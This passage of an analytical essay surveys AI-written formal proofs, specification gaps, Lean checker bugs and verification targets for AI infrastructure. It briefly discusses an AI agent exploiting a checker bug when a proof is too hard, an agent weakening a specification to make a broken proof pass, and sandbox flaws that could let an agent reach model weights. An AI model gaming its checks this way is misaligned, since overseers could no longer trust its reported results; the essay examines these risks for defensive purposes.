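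DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the proof's size as "over three million lines", less than half of the paper's figure. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news report, gives the size as more than six million lines and says that people had to review only about 1% of the code. The trusted lines are 0.9% of three million and 0.4% of 6.5 million, so the 1% seems to be based on the lower count. The two totals may differ because one includes files that the other leaves out, such as generated files.

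Schock reports that the work took four weeks and that Signal employees commented on the method. That is very fast for 6.5 million lines, five times the length of a seL4 proof that people have extended since 2009. The amount of human work is harder to estimate because it depends on how many people wrote and checked specifications and how much of the framework already existed.

To test the system, the team took two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, according to Schock, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove security, which could also mean that the agents weren't good enough. The proofs also show that the specification is strong enough to exclude both bugs. But two known bugs are a small test, and the specification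 could still have a gap elsewhere.

The proof covers only part of the library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the verified program as a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, so the proof doesn't cover group chats or the rest of the app, which displays messages and stores them on the phone. Signal's users run the same library code inside a much larger program.

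### A complete x86 program

Both projects chose instruction sets that are simpler to model than x86, which most servers and many laptops use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof covering a full run of a 64-bit x86 Linux program that includes glibc. They started in mid-September and published on 30 October, using frontier AI models guided by human experts.

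Much of the difficulty comes from code the program's author didn't write. Before a C program reaches its first function, main, the C library sets up memory and selects versions of common routines to suit the processor. A plain C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before main with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V.

One of the routines that glibc calls during this start-up is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. Leip gives its size in both libraries:

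| Version of strcmp | Instructions | Jumps | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| musl, compiled for RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc, hand-optimised for recent x86 processors | 316 | 45 | 12 |

Both versions meet the same specification, but the glibc version has 23 times as many instructions. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, the average in Anthropic's project, the first version would need about 460 lines and the glibc version about 10,400. A forecast that measured progress in verified machine instructions would count the glibc version as 23 times as much progress, although a user gets the same function. The extra proof is still useful because it covers the version people run.

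The theorem covers the program's execution from the moment Linux starts it to its exit, including the set-up of glibc, memory allocation, and input and output. Every run that reaches main must end as the specification prescribes. A run may crash or get stuck before main, but the theorem still limits what it can do in that case, such as what it may write to its output.

There are many assumptions. The processor must be the same model as in the team's development machine, Linux must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside the process may interfere with it. The program must also have a single thread and contain its own copy of glibc, whereas most Linux programs load a shared copy when they start. Leip presents the work as a research preview, so it is a demonstration under the counting rules. It contributes two things to a forecast: a reusable model of the processor most servers use,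 and evidence that agents can prove things about highly optimised machine code.

Leip argues that working on machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base and lets one model cover programs from any programming language. The drawbacks are that the proofs are larger and each covers only a single compiled file. A new compiler version can change thousands of instructions even if the source stays the same, and a person or an agent then has to repair the proof.

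### Comparison with the hand-proved record

The table lists the new results alongside seL4 and two related projects from November 2026. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly and verified in Lean. A dash marks a missing count.

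| Work | Code covered | Specification or trusted lines | Proof lines | Proof per unit of code | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | 4,900 | 165,000 | 22 per line of C | functional correctness |
| Anthropic and Theorem, typical program | 18,000 instructions | — | 600,000 | 33 per instruction | normal exit, no failed assertion |
| Anthropic and Theorem, total | 239 programs | — | 180 million | — | same |
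| AlphaProof Code | one harness program | 26,000 | 6.5 million | — | four security properties |
| Zellic and V12 | one x86 program | — | — | — | prescribed ending of each run |
| CPython in Lean | 4,071 functions, as copies | — | 613,318 with copies and specifications | 151 per function | properties of the copies |
| Verified Garbage (sum) | routines for six instruction sets | — | — | — | functional correctness, constant running time |

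Proof volume clearly grew faster than before, but how much faster depends on which project counts as the next record. seL4's own proof has doubled in size about every 6.3 years since 2009. From the same starting point, AlphaProof Code's 6.5 million lines give a doubling time of 3.4 years, and Anthropic's total gives 1.7 years. Anthropic's total covers more than one artefact, however, so it doesn't belong in a series of size records. The jump to 6.5 million lines may also be partly padding, since Sernau's rewrite of the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was less than a hundredth as long as the original.

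Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that the padding matters little because, at least in theory, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is right. Langley allows two exceptions. Engineers have to keep the proof in step with changing code, and checking a complicated proof can use enormous amounts of memory. These exceptions concern the resources needed to maintain and check a proof, so Langley's argument is another reason to measure what verification has achieved by the code and the statement rather than by proof length.

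Proofs also now cover much more code, and more kinds of it. By 2021, Huang and colleagues could find only 32 deployed systems with any substantial verification, and a single project has now covered entry points in 123 libraries. More importantly, the libraries' developers wrote them for ordinary use. CakeML's developers had expected that verifying a compiler not designed for verification would be prohibitive. Claude's proofs cover smaller programs and establish a weaker property than a compiler's correctness, but they remove much of the reason to think that only specially designed software can have a machine-checked proof.

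The size record for a single program seems not to have changed. A typical program from Anthropic's project has 3,000 to 6,000 lines of C, which makes it smaller than seL4. On the curve for weaker properties, it is much smaller than iFACTS, the British air traffic control system, which had 250,000 lines by 2021. One of the 239 programs would need at least 750,000 instructions to match iFACTS, over 40 times the typical size. CPython, with hundreds of thousands of lines of C, would be a better candidate for a record, but it doesn't qualify either.

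Andrews and Zhang's proofs are about Lean copies of CPython's functions. An agent writes each copy line by line, and tests compare it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone attempts a proof. A second agent then reviews the work. This has covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. But a copy that passes every test can still differ from the original on other inputs. For one function, which calculates the length of a range, every proof also assumes that the step is not zero, while the C code checks this with an assertion. Like Cedar's model, the copies are useful for finding bugs but do not count as verified code.

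Specifications have grown much less than proofs. AlphaProof Code has 26,000 trusted lines, about five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, and part of that increase is the processor model. Its proof is 39 times as long as seL4's refinement proofs. The specification for the 123 libraries consisted mostly of one general property and the existing harnesses. Language models wrote the far more demanding specifications for Verified Garbage, which require each routine to compute exactly what the algorithm prescribes and to take the same time whatever the secret data. But people still had to review those specifications, and cryptographic algorithms already have precise published definitions. Most of the libraries in OSS-Fuzz have no comparable definition of what they should do.

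The results also don't settle how proofs grow with the size of a program. If effort follows the square rule, a single program as large as all 239 together would need 239 times as much proof, or about 34 billion lines instead of 143 million. The rule may overestimate the proof needed here, because the absence of crashes often depends more on local facts, such as the length of one buffer, than on invariants that span the whole program. The sizes and proof lengths of the 239 programs would make a good test, since quadratic and linear growth should be easy to tell apart if the programs vary enough in size. It would also be a rare comparison of programs from different developers that used the same prover and property throughout.

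## Costs that cheap proofs leave in place

Anthropic and Theorem needed hardly any new specification for their 239 theorems, but stronger properties take more human work. Someone has to decide what the software should do, check that the formal statement matches that intent, and keep the proof valid as the code changes. The total cost can't fall below the cost of this work, however cheap proofs become. For a program the size of seL4, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold reduction in proof cost might lower the total by only 16%.

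### Donaldson's four problems of scale

Donaldson divides the challenge of scaling up formal methods into four problems: the length of proofs, the limits of automatic algorithms, the tools that real code requires, and the teams that do the work. Language models help most with the length of proofs, since they can write long ones and the proof checker rejects their mistakes.

Language models help least with algorithms such as model checking, which automatically explores every state a system can reach. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states, and an eleventh raises that to a hundred billion. A language model can't reduce this number, but it can sometimes avoid the search by writing a proof, because one invariant covers all the states at once. Donaldson suspects that language models are good at writing proofs because it is more like programming than like exhaustive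 search.

The tool problem arises because real code contains macros, inline assembly and other features that research tools often ignore. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finding tool, had to parse the many dialects of C that their customers' compilers accepted before they could analyse the customers' code. Coding agents can now quickly write the code needed to adapt tools in this way, though Donaldson leaves open whether they will produce good long-lived software. Quality matters because a tool that parses the code incorrectly produces a proof about a different program.

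*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 practitioners, 19 of whom said that verification requires a lot of expertise. Donaldson, who had never used Lean before 2026, completed a sizeable proof in it with the help of AI, but expects AI to leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know just enough to be effective. Having fewer experts could make specifications harder to review, since a proof checker cannot do the reviewing.

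### Specifications that are wrong although the proof passes

Baumann and colleagues already called specification the bottleneck in 2012. When PikeOS's documentation was too vague to formalise, they could read the code to find out what the system was supposed to do, but they warn that this can copy the code's mistakes into the specification. An AI agent that derives specifications from source code runs the same risk.

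Other mistakes come from cases that the specification leaves out. Here is an invented function for a bank account:

```
withdraw(balance, amount)  returns  balance − amount

specification:   if 0 < amount <= balance,
                 the result is balance − amount
```

The call withdraw(100, −50) returns 150, so a customer can gain money by withdrawing a negative amount. The function still meets its specification, which requires nothing when the amount is negative. If the team verifies the rest of the program too, it must prove that every call passes a positive amount, but unverified code can pass any amount. Eight of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed described connecting verified code to unverified code as a major challenge.

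Specification mistakes also occur in published software. *A Strange Attractor* cites a 2024 paper that found ten in libraries, including an encryption library from AWS.

Eleven of the 29 practitioners said verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. One called "transcribing the user intent" the bottleneck, and another found specifications harder to understand than code. But twelve named the proof as one of the hardest parts. They answered before the release of the late-2025 models, which Donaldson considers a step change in AI's ability to write proofs, so writing proofs is probably a smaller part of the difficulty now.

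*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can write the specifications. Each agent received a Python program with its description and tests, and had to produce a Lean version with theorems and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated how closely the theorems matched reference theorems that human curators prepared with AI help.

| System | Files that Lean accepts | Stated theorems proved | Match with reference theorems, from 0 to 1 |
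|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 24% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one attempt without feedback | 31% | 28% | 0.105 |

The first column can reach 100% because Lean accepts files with unproved theorems as long as the gaps are marked. Miranda and colleagues conclude that formulating theorems is a bottleneck "at least as severe as proof search".

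The two rows for Sonnet 4.6 are the most informative because they show the same model with and without feedback from Lean. Feedback raised the share of accepted files from 31% to 100%, but the theorems did not match the references any better. Lean can detect a malformed file or an incomplete proof, but it cannot detect that a theorem fails to capture what the program is meant to do.

The comparison with proof search is less convincing. An AI model rates the match, and a useful theorem loses marks if the curators chose a different one. A separate AI judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.61). Only about 57% of the theorems in the references were fully proved. The agents proved few of their own theorems, whereas the best configuration in *Vero* proved 87% of the specifications it was given. Proving has therefore improved a great deal since VeriBench tested its models,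 and stating theorems may have improved too.

### Models of languages and processors

A proof about a program also depends on a mathematical model of the programming language or processor, and some languages have no complete model. Banks and governments still use COBOL, and each vendor has extended it differently. According to A Strange Attractor, researchers who tried to formalise it in the 1990s said their work applied to only "40% of COBOL". Python has a reference manual, but Andrews and Zhang point out that in practice the language is whatever CPython does. VeriBench avoids this problem by asking for proofs about Lean versions of the programs, so even a perfect score would not certify the original Python.

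Lean had no usable model of its built-in floating-point numbers until August 2026. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes one that lets users prove, for example, that floating-point 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3. The developers compared the model with the real implementation on a standard set of test cases. Such tests can miss errors, so users still have to trust that the model is right.

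Making proofs easier to produce does not remove the need for this kind of trust, but many projects can share the work behind it. Once somebody has written and tested a good model of Arm processors, like the one among AlphaProof Code's 26,000 trusted lines, every later proof about Arm code can use it, whereas a specification usually applies to only one program.

### Bugs in the proof checker

In July 2026, Lean's proof checker accepted a false theorem. On 25 July, the researcher Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean's official checker and an independent one called nanoda. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

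De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to how the checker handled nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. To process such a type, the checker builds an auxiliary one. If the original type had a parameter that its fields never mentioned, this step dropped the parameter, and the checker never examined its contents. An invalid expression hidden there could make the checker accept a contradiction, and therefore any theorem.

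Nanoda did check that place, but the version Kumar used had a bug unrelated to Lean's, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week before someone reported the Lean bug. The old version accepted the hidden expression. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the report on 28 July. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug could have let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even under comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Six days earlier, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced a fix for a less serious bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the checker. The Lean Language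 Reference lists twelve changes to the checker in the release of 10 August, two of which fix bugs that could fool comparator. De Moura's reaction to the Collatz exploit was "This is going to keep happening," according to a security notice from Openwall (2026).

An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger these bugs, because the exploits bypass the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions for the checker. The greater worry is that an AI agent might look for a bug because the proof is too hard. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent try this unprompted.

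Breitner, who works on Lean, responded to the bugs by trying to build a checker that cannot accept a false theorem. The first version, begun with Claude on 30 July, was too slow because it justified each step in set theory as it ran. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude then wrote its successor, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one.

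Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official checker.

Trusting the theorem still requires trusting the official checker, which checked con-leche's own proof, and assuming that set theory is consistent. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* had reported a memory error in the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug could make both checkers accept a wrong proof only if Lean and Rust had matching bugs, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

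Con-leche and con-ron were part of Lean by 15 October, eleven weeks after Breitner's first experiment. Lean4lean, an earlier project to verify a Lean checker, has taken several years. So although AI made the checker's bugs easier to exploit, it also made a verified replacement much faster to build. Of the obstacles outside the proofs, the checker is probably the least likely to limit the growth of verified software.

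### Reading and rechecking machine-written proofs

A correct checker shows only that the formal statement is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposes tests for AI-written proofs in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard begins by asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning:

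```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n >= 3:   a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake, because no proof exists. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof and the mistake can go unnoticed.

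Both kinds of mistake could affect Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means. If one of them described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. Buzzard therefore regards the proof itself as the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. But an extra group on the list would only weaken the theorem, and the proof would still pass. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

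Lean code published with a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not even state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but anyone who counted all 290 as verified would be wrong about roughly one in eight.

AI provers don't reduce the time people spend reading definitions. At a hypothetical rate of 50 lines an hour, one reviewer would need nearly three 40-hour weeks to read the 5,600 lines.

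Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

De Moura mentions a larger proof, of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. Con-leche checks about 25,000 lines a second, based on de Moura's count of 2.5 million lines in Mathlib. If its speed stayed constant, it would check 50 million lines in 33 minutes and a billion in about 11 hours. Compiling takes far longer. At the rate of the original Riemann proof, compiling a billion lines would take 50 days.

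The time con-leche needs would be acceptable, but de Moura warns that independent checking in its present form won't work for projects of this size. Lean has to export the whole development for another checker, which then checks all of it from the beginning. De Moura wants a more compact format and checkers that examine only what has changed.

Part of the burden comes from Lean's design, which stores every proof so that other programs can recheck it. Isabelle can discard each proof after checking it, because only its built-in rules of inference can create a theorem. Paulson, who created Isabelle, considers stored proofs a waste of memory in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the original checker had missed, and notes that both checkers accepted the Collatz exploit. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda, an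 independent checker, catches every bug Selsam had found. That is a good reason to keep the stored proofs, at least when an untrusted AI wrote them.

### Upkeep and adoption

Proofs also need updating when the software changes. The seL4 team spent about a person-year updating its proofs after adding one feature, reply capabilities, which govern how a program may answer a message. The original refinement proofs took 11 person-years, so about a dozen such features would have taken more work than the original proofs. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that real programs change constantly and that verifying a modified program may be no easier than verifying the original.

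Solver-based proofs are brittle, which makes them harder to maintain, and AWS identified this brittleness as an obstacle to Dafny's adoption. In Brugger and colleagues' study, 12 of 29 practitioners raised proof maintenance as a problem and 8 complained of unstable proofs. Proofs written in proof assistants need upkeep too. Lean's August release changed how the system compares types by default, so some existing proofs need repair even though the programs they verify have not changed.

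Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at such repairs. An agent could watch for proofs that break after an update, then adjust invariants and solver settings until they pass again. Sergey's experience of fast repairs on Move supports this. If repair becomes automatic, the argument from 1979 will be much weaker. But the largest machine-written proofs are only a few months old, so nobody knows yet how much work it will take to maintain them over several years.

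If a new feature changes what the program should do, the specification has to change too. An agent that repairs proofs automatically and is allowed to edit the specification can make a broken proof pass by weakening the theorem, so someone has to review every edit to it.

Even a well-maintained proof achieves little if nobody uses the program. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but developers mostly kept using OpenSSL. A Strange Attractor explains that applications would have to be rewritten for miTLS, because it offers a different set of functions. AI could help with the rewriting, but it would do less about incentives, because everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from its verification while the maintainers bear most of the burden.

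### A simple cost model

Specification, proof and upkeep can be combined in one formula:

```
total  =  S  +  P/a  +  n × (s + p/a)
```

*S* is the effort of writing and reviewing the specification, and *P* is the effort of proving the program by hand. AI divides all proof effort by *a*. The program changes *n* times over its lifetime, and each change takes *s* effort for the specification and *p* effort to repair the proof by hand.

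For seL4, S was about 0.5 person-years, P was 11, and p was 1 for reply capabilities. The other figures are invented. Suppose there are ten such changes, each taking 0.05 person-years of specification work. The last column of the table describes a program with less clear requirements, where all specification work takes ten times as long.

| Reduction in proof effort (a) | Total with seL4's specification effort | Total with ten times the specification effort |
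|---|---|---|
| none | 22.0 person-years | 31.0 person-years |
| 10 times | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| 100 times | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1.02 | 10.02 |
| free proofs | 1.0 | 10.0 |

In the last column, the first tenfold reduction in proof effort saves 19 person-years, the second saves two, and the third saves about two months. Once proofs take a hundredth of the original effort, halving the specification work would save five person-years, far more than eliminating the remaining proof work would.

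The result changes for larger programs if proofs grow with the square of program size. Take a program k times the size of seL4 and leave out upkeep. If specifications grow in proportion to code, the specification takes k × S and the proof takes k² × P/a. The two are equal when:

```
k  =  a × S / P
```

Based on seL4's figures, if proofs became a hundred times cheaper, specification would cost more than proof for programs of up to about 34,000 lines of code, 4.5 times the size of seL4. Proof would still cost more for larger programs. A further tenfold reduction would raise that threshold to 340,000 lines. Cheaper proofs would therefore still make much larger programs affordable, even when they save almost nothing on a program like seL4. But if designers can divide a large program into independent modules the size of seL4, specification will cost more than proof whatever the program's size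 once AI has made proofs more than 22 times cheaper.

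## Which sizes would matter for AI

Proving something about the software around an AI model could mean verifying anywhere from a few thousand lines of code to 40 million, depending on what the proof has to guarantee. The smallest useful targets are no larger than programs that people have already verified. For the model itself, size is only part of the problem, because nobody has a specification of safe behaviour.

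Each distance in this section is the number of doublings from one of two records: seL4's 10,000 lines for functional correctness or iFACTS's 250,000 lines for weaker properties. Starting from CompCert's estimated 19,000 lines instead of seL4's would shorten each distance on the functional-correctness curve by 0.9 doublings.

### Isolation around AI systems

AI agents write and run programs, usually inside a virtual machine or another sandbox that limits what they can reach. A bug in the hypervisor could let an agent, or an attacker who controls one, read other customers' data or the model's weights. A proof of the hypervisor would need to establish confidentiality and integrity, as several kernel proofs already do.

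The code can also be small. SeKVM's developers put everything that protects the virtual machines' data into 3,800 lines, and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine applies the same idea in a commercial cloud. Verifying an existing hypervisor unchanged would involve much more code. Hyper-V has about 100,000 lines, which is 3.3 doublings beyond seL4.

These proofs do not yet cover the GPU, the processor that does most of the model's arithmetic, or the software that controls it. Prompts and weights pass through both the GPU's memory and that software. A correct hypervisor also doesn't help if somebody connects the sandbox to the wrong network. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, treats misconfiguration, deception of staff and tampering with suppliers as problems that proofs cannot prevent. It estimates that the remaining attacks,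 which work only by sending data to flawed code, cause 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

### Software that serves models to users

Serving software loads a model's weights, collects requests from many users and returns the answers. It often reads model files from strangers. CanSecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, the summary of a security talk, describes memory-safety faults across engines such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The software uses numbers in a model file to set memory sizes and addresses, and individually valid numbers may be invalid in combination. For example, if a file declares a table of 1,000 rows and elsewhere refers to row 5,000, a program that looks up that row reads memory outside the table.

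Keystone is a project by Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL to build verified serving software with AI and proof assistants. They want stronger guarantees than memory safety because they are concerned about leaks between customers who share a GPU and about attacks that shut a service down.

Donaldson points out that serving has an unusually clear specification for such a large system. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes each next token (a word or part of a word) as a fixed mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. In simplified form, the specification is:

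```
f(W, r)  =  the answer that a model with weights W gives to request r alone

for all W, all r and all other requests arriving at the same time:
    the server's answer to r  =  f(W, r)
```

Here r includes any random numbers used to choose between possible next tokens. A straightforward program for f is short but slow. Fast servers therefore store the intermediate results of a request in scattered blocks of memory (paged attention), reuse earlier results when two requests begin with the same text (prefix caching), and process many users' requests together (continuous batching). Each technique adds a new way for users' data to get mixed up. If the theorem holds, one user's request cannot change another's answer, because f(W, r) depends only on r and the weights.

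Two difficulties remain even with such a clear specification. The first is that rounding makes the result of floating-point addition depend on the order. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes requests together may change the order, which can change the answer if two possible next tokens are almost tied. The specification must either fix the order or state how much error it allows. The second difficulty is that a server can return every answer correctly and still save the prompts to a file. Prefix caching can also leak information through timing, since a fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

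Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, addresses the problem of saved prompts. "ZDR" stands for zero data retention, a promise by the provider not to keep customers' data. The software company Notion disclosed that one of its providers, Fireworks AI, had kept data despite such a promise. Special hardware can show a customer which program is running, but the customer still needs evidence that this program doesn't leak. Kang and colleagues offer two proofs:

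- Verity is a service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through that customer's encrypted channel. Memory safety would not be enough for this, because a server can use leftovers from one patient's records in another person's answer without ever making an invalid memory access.
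- Bastion is a proof about llama2.c, an existing program of about 700 lines of C that runs language models. The compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. The theorem does not require the answers to be right.

Small serving programs already have proofs, but production engines are far larger. If one has 300,000 lines (a rough assumption, not a published count), it is 4.9 doublings beyond seL4 but only 0.3 beyond iFACTS. A proof of memory safety for such an engine would cover only slightly more code than the existing record, while a full proof that it meets the specification above would cover thirty times as much code as seL4's.

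ARIA's funding call, which also pays for Keystone, gives an idea of how much AI would have to contribute. It offers £20 million in total and roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. It expects teams of two to four people to work for 10 to 15 months, or between 1.7 and 5 person-years. At Theorem Labs' median rate for projects done by hand, that is enough time to verify 4,300 to 12,800 lines. The four- to fivefold saving that Sergey had on Move would raise this to about 17,000 to 64,000. To verify 300,000 lines, even the largest team working for the full 15 months would have to work 23 times as fast as the median. Keystone's researchers can avoid some of this work by writing a smaller server designed for proof.

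ARIA also allows up to £200,000 of computing per eight-week sprint, which could total £1.6 million over 15 months, nearly half of a large grant. In each sprint, a team builds and proves for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing it and choosing the next target. ARIA sets no goal for the number of lines, but it asks teams to become more ambitious as AI improves.

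### Compilers and GPU code

CompCert can compile a server's C code for ordinary processors, but GPU code goes through other, unverified compilers. Donaldson's randomised tests found previously unknown bugs in several vendors' products. A widely used compiler such as GCC has at least hundreds of thousands of lines, which makes it at least about five doublings larger than seL4. Nobody has to verify the compiler if the proof is about the machine code, as in Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries. Such a proof for GPU code would first need a mathematical model of the GPU's instructions, like those that already exist for Arm and RISC-V.

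GPU routines are another target. Programmers also call these kernels, but they are unrelated to operating-system kernels. Thousands of threads run the same routine at once. A common bug is the data race, in which two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. Suppose a counter is at 10 and two threads each add 1. If both read the 10 before either writes, both write 11, and one addition is lost.

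Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and Microsoft Research built GPUVerify to prove automatically that a GPU routine has no data races. They chose this narrow property so that users would have to write few proofs by hand, but the fragility of automatic solvers still caused problems. GPU routines are fairly independent of one another, so the work of verifying them should grow roughly with their number and not with the square of their total length. They should therefore be much easier to verify than a monolithic program of the same size.

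### The whole of Linux

Most AI systems run on Linux. The simplest estimate of what a proof would cost multiplies its length by the price of seL4, rounded up to $400 per line:

```
40,000,000 lines  ×  $400 per line  =  $16 billion
```

By a very rough estimate, the core software of a complete Linux system exceeds 250 million lines, which would raise the price to about $100 billion.

The $16 billion estimate holds only if a line costs the same however large the program is. Under the square rule, verifying Linux would take 16 million times seL4's 20 person-years, or 320 million person-years. That would cost $44 trillion at $139,000 per person-year, the lower of the two labour costs implied by seL4's published prices. Neither figure is a realistic budget. Linux consists largely of drivers, which are more separate from one another than the parts of a microkernel, so verifying it should cost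 well below $44 trillion.

Even if AI did all the proofs, people would still have to specify what the software should do. seL4's specifications took about half a person-year for 7,500 lines of code. In proportion, Linux's would take about 2,700 person-years, or $370 million. The abstract specification alone would have about 26 million lines, and one person reading 50 lines an hour would need about 300 years of full-time work to read it once. Linux would also be harder to specify, because much of its intended behaviour exists only in its code, whereas seL4's developers knew what they wanted the kernel to do.

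Linux is the most distant of the software targets, at 12 doublings beyond seL4. It is also probably the least necessary for AI safety, because a server needs only a fraction of Linux's drivers, and a small verified core can protect the data even if Linux fails.

### The model itself

The program that runs a language model can be tiny. For example, llama2.c has 700 lines and can run a model with seven billion parameters, which are numbers set by training. Kang and colleagues' proof about that program holds for any parameters in the supported format, so they did not have to examine the parameters themselves. This also means that their theorem applies equally to a helpful model and to one trained to deceive its users. A verifier has to reason about the parameters to prove anything about what a model will answer.

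Neural-network verification does this for some narrow properties, most often local robustness. This means that small changes to one particular input cannot change the network's answer. Here is an invented network with two inputs, x and y, that reports a stop sign when the score is positive:

```
h      =  max(0, 2x − y)
score  =  h − 1
```

For a picture with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the score is 0.5. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2x − y lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and the score lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The score is always positive, so the network classifies every picture in that range as a stop sign.

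Larger networks are harder to verify because of functions such as max(0, ...). If the value inside could be either positive or negative, an exact proof may have to treat the two cases separately. Thirty such neurons (the units of a network, like h above) can produce more than a billion combinations of cases. Verifiers avoid checking many of these by using approximate bounds, but if the bounds are too loose, the proof fails even though the property is true.

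*Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an undated overview from Delegation Risk Framework, puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised cases, for properties such as local robustness. That figure is only a rough guide, and it can't be compared directly with a model's parameter count, since one neuron may have thousands of parameters.

The main problem is defining the property to prove, and verifying a larger network would not solve it. Local robustness has an exact definition, but it only requires the network to give the same answer for one input and its close neighbours, and that answer may be wrong. For a language model, people want guarantees such as "it never helps anyone build a weapon". Nobody has written that as a mathematical condition on text, and whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and does next.

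The table shows how many doublings each target lies beyond each of the two records. A dash means the comparison makes no sense or there is no usable count.

| Target | Size | Specification | Beyond seL4 (functional correctness) | Beyond iFACTS (weaker properties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation core designed for proof | 4,000 to 10,000 lines | confidentiality, integrity, functional correctness | reached | reached |
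| Existing hypervisor, such as Hyper-V | 100,000 lines | same | 3.3 | size reached |
| Minimal serving program, such as llama2.c | 700 lines | each answer equals f(W, r) | size reached | reached |
| Production serving engine | 300,000 lines (assumed) | same, and no leaks | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| GPU routines | many short programs | no data races; correct arithmetic | — | — |
| Existing compiler, such as GCC | hundreds of thousands of lines or more | compiled code behaves as the source allows | about 5 or more | — |
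| Linux | 40 million lines | none for the whole system | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| Large language model | billions of parameters | none agreed for safe behaviour | — | — |

### The dispute over proof-based safety

Some researchers nevertheless want AI safety to rest on proof. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find its flaws. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI's behaviour meets the specification.

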